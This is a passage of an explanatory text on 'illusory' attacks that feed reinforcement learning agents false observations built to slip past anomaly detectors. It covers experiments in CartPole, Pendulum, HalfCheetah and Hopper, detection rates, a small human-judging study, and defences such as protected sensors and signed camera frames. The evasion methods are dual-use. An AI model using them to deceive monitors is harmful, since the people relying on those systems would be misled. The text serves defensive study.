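Russo and Proutiere also show how to compute a lower limit on detectability for a given amount of damage by replacing the information rate with an upper bound. An operator with a model of the system could use this limit to compare policies before deploying them, and might choose a policy that earns slightly less reward because attacks on it are easier to detect.

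### Four control tasks and ten participants

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested illusory attacks on observations in four simulated tasks. In CartPole, their perfect attack first shows the agent a mirror image of the true starting position. Mirrored positions are equally common at the start, so nothing looks unusual. The attacker then simulates how the false position would respond to each of the agent's actions and shows the agent the results, so the agent balances the simulated pole while the real one falls.

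They also used reinforcement learning to train attacks, penalizing observations that departed from the environment's normal dynamics. The table compares both kinds of illusory attack with the learned adversary of Zhang's team. The trained attacks could change each number by up to 0.2 on a scale where the largest normal value is 1, while the perfect attack had no size limit. "Detected" is the share of episodes that triggered an alarm.

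| Task | Clean return | Zhang's adversary: return | Detected | Trained illusory: return | Detected | Perfect illusory: return | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 | −1,387 | 97.7% | −1,170 | 4.9% | −1,205 | 3.6% |
| CartPole | 500 | 9 | 99.7% | 9 | 3.7% | 30 | 3.1% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | −1,644 | 97.1% | −179 | 4.7% | 6 | 3.3% |
| Hopper | 958 | −762 | 95.6% | −158 | 3.5% | 679 | 3.2% |

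The detector also flagged 3.1% to 3.4% of clean episodes, so its alarms were almost useless against illusory attacks. Staying hidden did not reduce the damage an attacker could do in CartPole, but in HalfCheetah the trained illusory attack reduced the return by 2,774, compared with 4,238 for Zhang's adversary. If an alarm prevents all the damage, however, the average loss per episode is about 2,640 for the illusory attack and only 123 for Zhang's adversary.

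The perfect attack did much less harm in Hopper than in the other environments. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that this is because the robot moves its foot independently of what it observes. They also built these attacks from the symmetry of the starting positions, without searching for the most harmful attacks.

These figures come from an early version of the study, in which the detector used a small forecasting network with two layers of ten units and raised an alarm as soon as one forecast error exceeded a threshold. In the version published in 2024, Franzmeyer and colleagues replaced this detector with the ensemble dynamics model with CUSUM, again at a false-positive rate of 3%. The new detector caught the earlier attacks almost every time but rarely caught illusory attacks.

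The trained attacks may have escaped detection only because the detector's model of the physics was imperfect, so their results don't establish a statistical limit. The attacker had access to the real physics engine, while the detector had to learn an approximation from clean play. In the early tests, only the starting position was random, and each later state followed exactly from the previous state and action. A detector with a perfect model could therefore have caught any observation that departed even slightly from the physics. The perfect attacks don't depend on errors in the detector's model, because the false history obeys the same physics as a real one.

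In a separate test, ten graduate students watched short videos of Pendulum and CartPole after an introduction to how each normally behaves. They judged 81% of the videos under Zhang's attack suspicious, compared with 32% of those under a trained illusory attack and 34% of the clean videos. The study is too small to show that people can't tell illusory attacks from clean videos. The percentages fit 108 judgements of each kind, which would mean nine participants instead of ten. With that many judgements, the students could have been about ten percentage points more likely to flag an illusory attack than a clean video without the test detecting it. The CartPole videos also lasted only ten frames, which left little time to notice anything.

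Standard defences reduced the damage only slightly. With no defence, the trained illusory attacks achieved 67% of the largest possible reduction in return, on a scale that Franzmeyer's team set separately for each task. Adding random noise to the observations lowered this to 59%, and training the agent against an adversary lowered it to 65%.

### What the attacker needs

A perfect illusory attacker has to control everything the agent observes, usually from the first step. In a deterministic task such as CartPole, an unaltered first observation would determine what every later observation should be, so any later alteration would be inconsistent with the task's dynamics. An attacker who starts mid-episode needs random events that make false observations plausible, such as a new object that could appear on either side of the screen.

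The attacker also needs a large perturbation budget, because once the real pole has fallen, the attacker has to replace the whole observation to show an upright pole. The tiny pixel changes in many Atari attacks couldn't hide a ball that has already passed the paddle.

Finally, the attacker needs to observe the agent's actions and simulate their consequences as fast as the agent acts. Small simulation errors add up over the steps of an episode, just as divergence adds up over separate episodes. If the average divergence between simulation and reality is 0.001 per step, the total over a 1,000-step episode is 1. A good detector might then catch the attacker in a single episode, but only if its model of normal play is accurate enough to reveal such small differences. These requirements are easy to meet in a video game, where the attacker can run a second copy of the game. Simulating a busy street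 as seen by several cameras would be much harder.

*CIVA* (2026) uses a simpler version of the illusory attack as a baseline against agents with visual world models. This version penalises the distance between each altered frame and a predicted clean one, and keeps the change within a perturbation budget. A frame-by-frame penalty doesn't limit the divergence of the whole history, so a detector that catches this version may still miss a perfect illusory attack. No defence designed specifically against illusory attacks appears to have been published.

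### Evidence from outside the attacked channel

Observing for longer helps a detector catch any attack that leaves some divergence, particularly if the detector remembers earlier steps. Franzmeyer and colleagues describe a process that passes through B or C and later ends in E or F. Suppose that all four combinations are equally likely in clean play, but under attack B always leads to E, and C to F. Each transition still has its normal probability, so a detector that looks only one step back would find nothing. A detector that remembers the whole path could raise an alarm after five episodes in a row that fit this pattern, which has a probability of 1/32 in clean play. A perfect illusory attack leaves no divergence, so more time and memory don't help.

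A second sensor outside the attacker's reach can help even if it is poor. Suppose the agent in the one-step task has a protected sensor that identifies the true state correctly 70% of the time. In clean play, the sensor agrees with the report in 70% of the episodes. Under the illusory attack, the report is true in only a third of the episodes, so the agreement falls to

$$\tfrac13\times0.7+\tfrac23\times0.3\approx43\%.$$

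After 50 episodes, the expected number of agreements is 35 without an attack and about 22 with one, a difference of nearly four standard deviations. The sensor rules out every perfect illusory attack in this task, because any lie changes how often some combination of report and sensor reading occurs. The attacker could still lie occasionally, but each lie would leave some evidence.

In more complicated tasks, the value of a protected sensor depends on what it measures. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested this in CartPole by letting the attacker alter either the cart readings or the pole readings, but not both. Without special training, the agent's return was about 9 or 10 in both cases. After training against an illusory adversary, its return was 182 with unaltered pole readings but only 16 with unaltered cart readings, compared with 500 without an attack. The agent therefore needs an informative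 sensor and has to learn when to rely on it. The experiment did not test whether a detector could use the unaltered readings to raise an alarm.

A reward signal that the attacker can't alter would expose the attack in the one-step task even faster. In clean play, the agent always earns either 2 or 1/2. Under the illusory attack, it earns nothing in two thirds of the episodes, so a single zero proves that something is wrong. The chance of seeing no zero in three episodes is $(1/3)^3\approx4\%$. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the agent has no independent reward signal while it runs, which rules out this test.

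Because software may be unable to recognise an illusory attack, Franzmeyer and colleagues recommend protecting the hardware and the system as a whole. One way is to authenticate the sensor data. A camera can use a secret key to compute a short code for each image, and the agent's computer can check the code before using the image. An attacker without the key can't produce a valid code for an altered image, however normal it looks. The code should also cover the time or a frame number, so that the attacker can't replay old images with valid codes.

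Authentication shows that an image came from the camera and that nobody changed it on the way. It doesn't protect against an attacker who has stolen the key or who manipulates the scene in front of the lens. If someone places a screen showing an empty road in front of a car's camera, the camera will correctly sign a picture of an empty road. A radar sensor could reveal the deception, unless the attacker has fooled it too.
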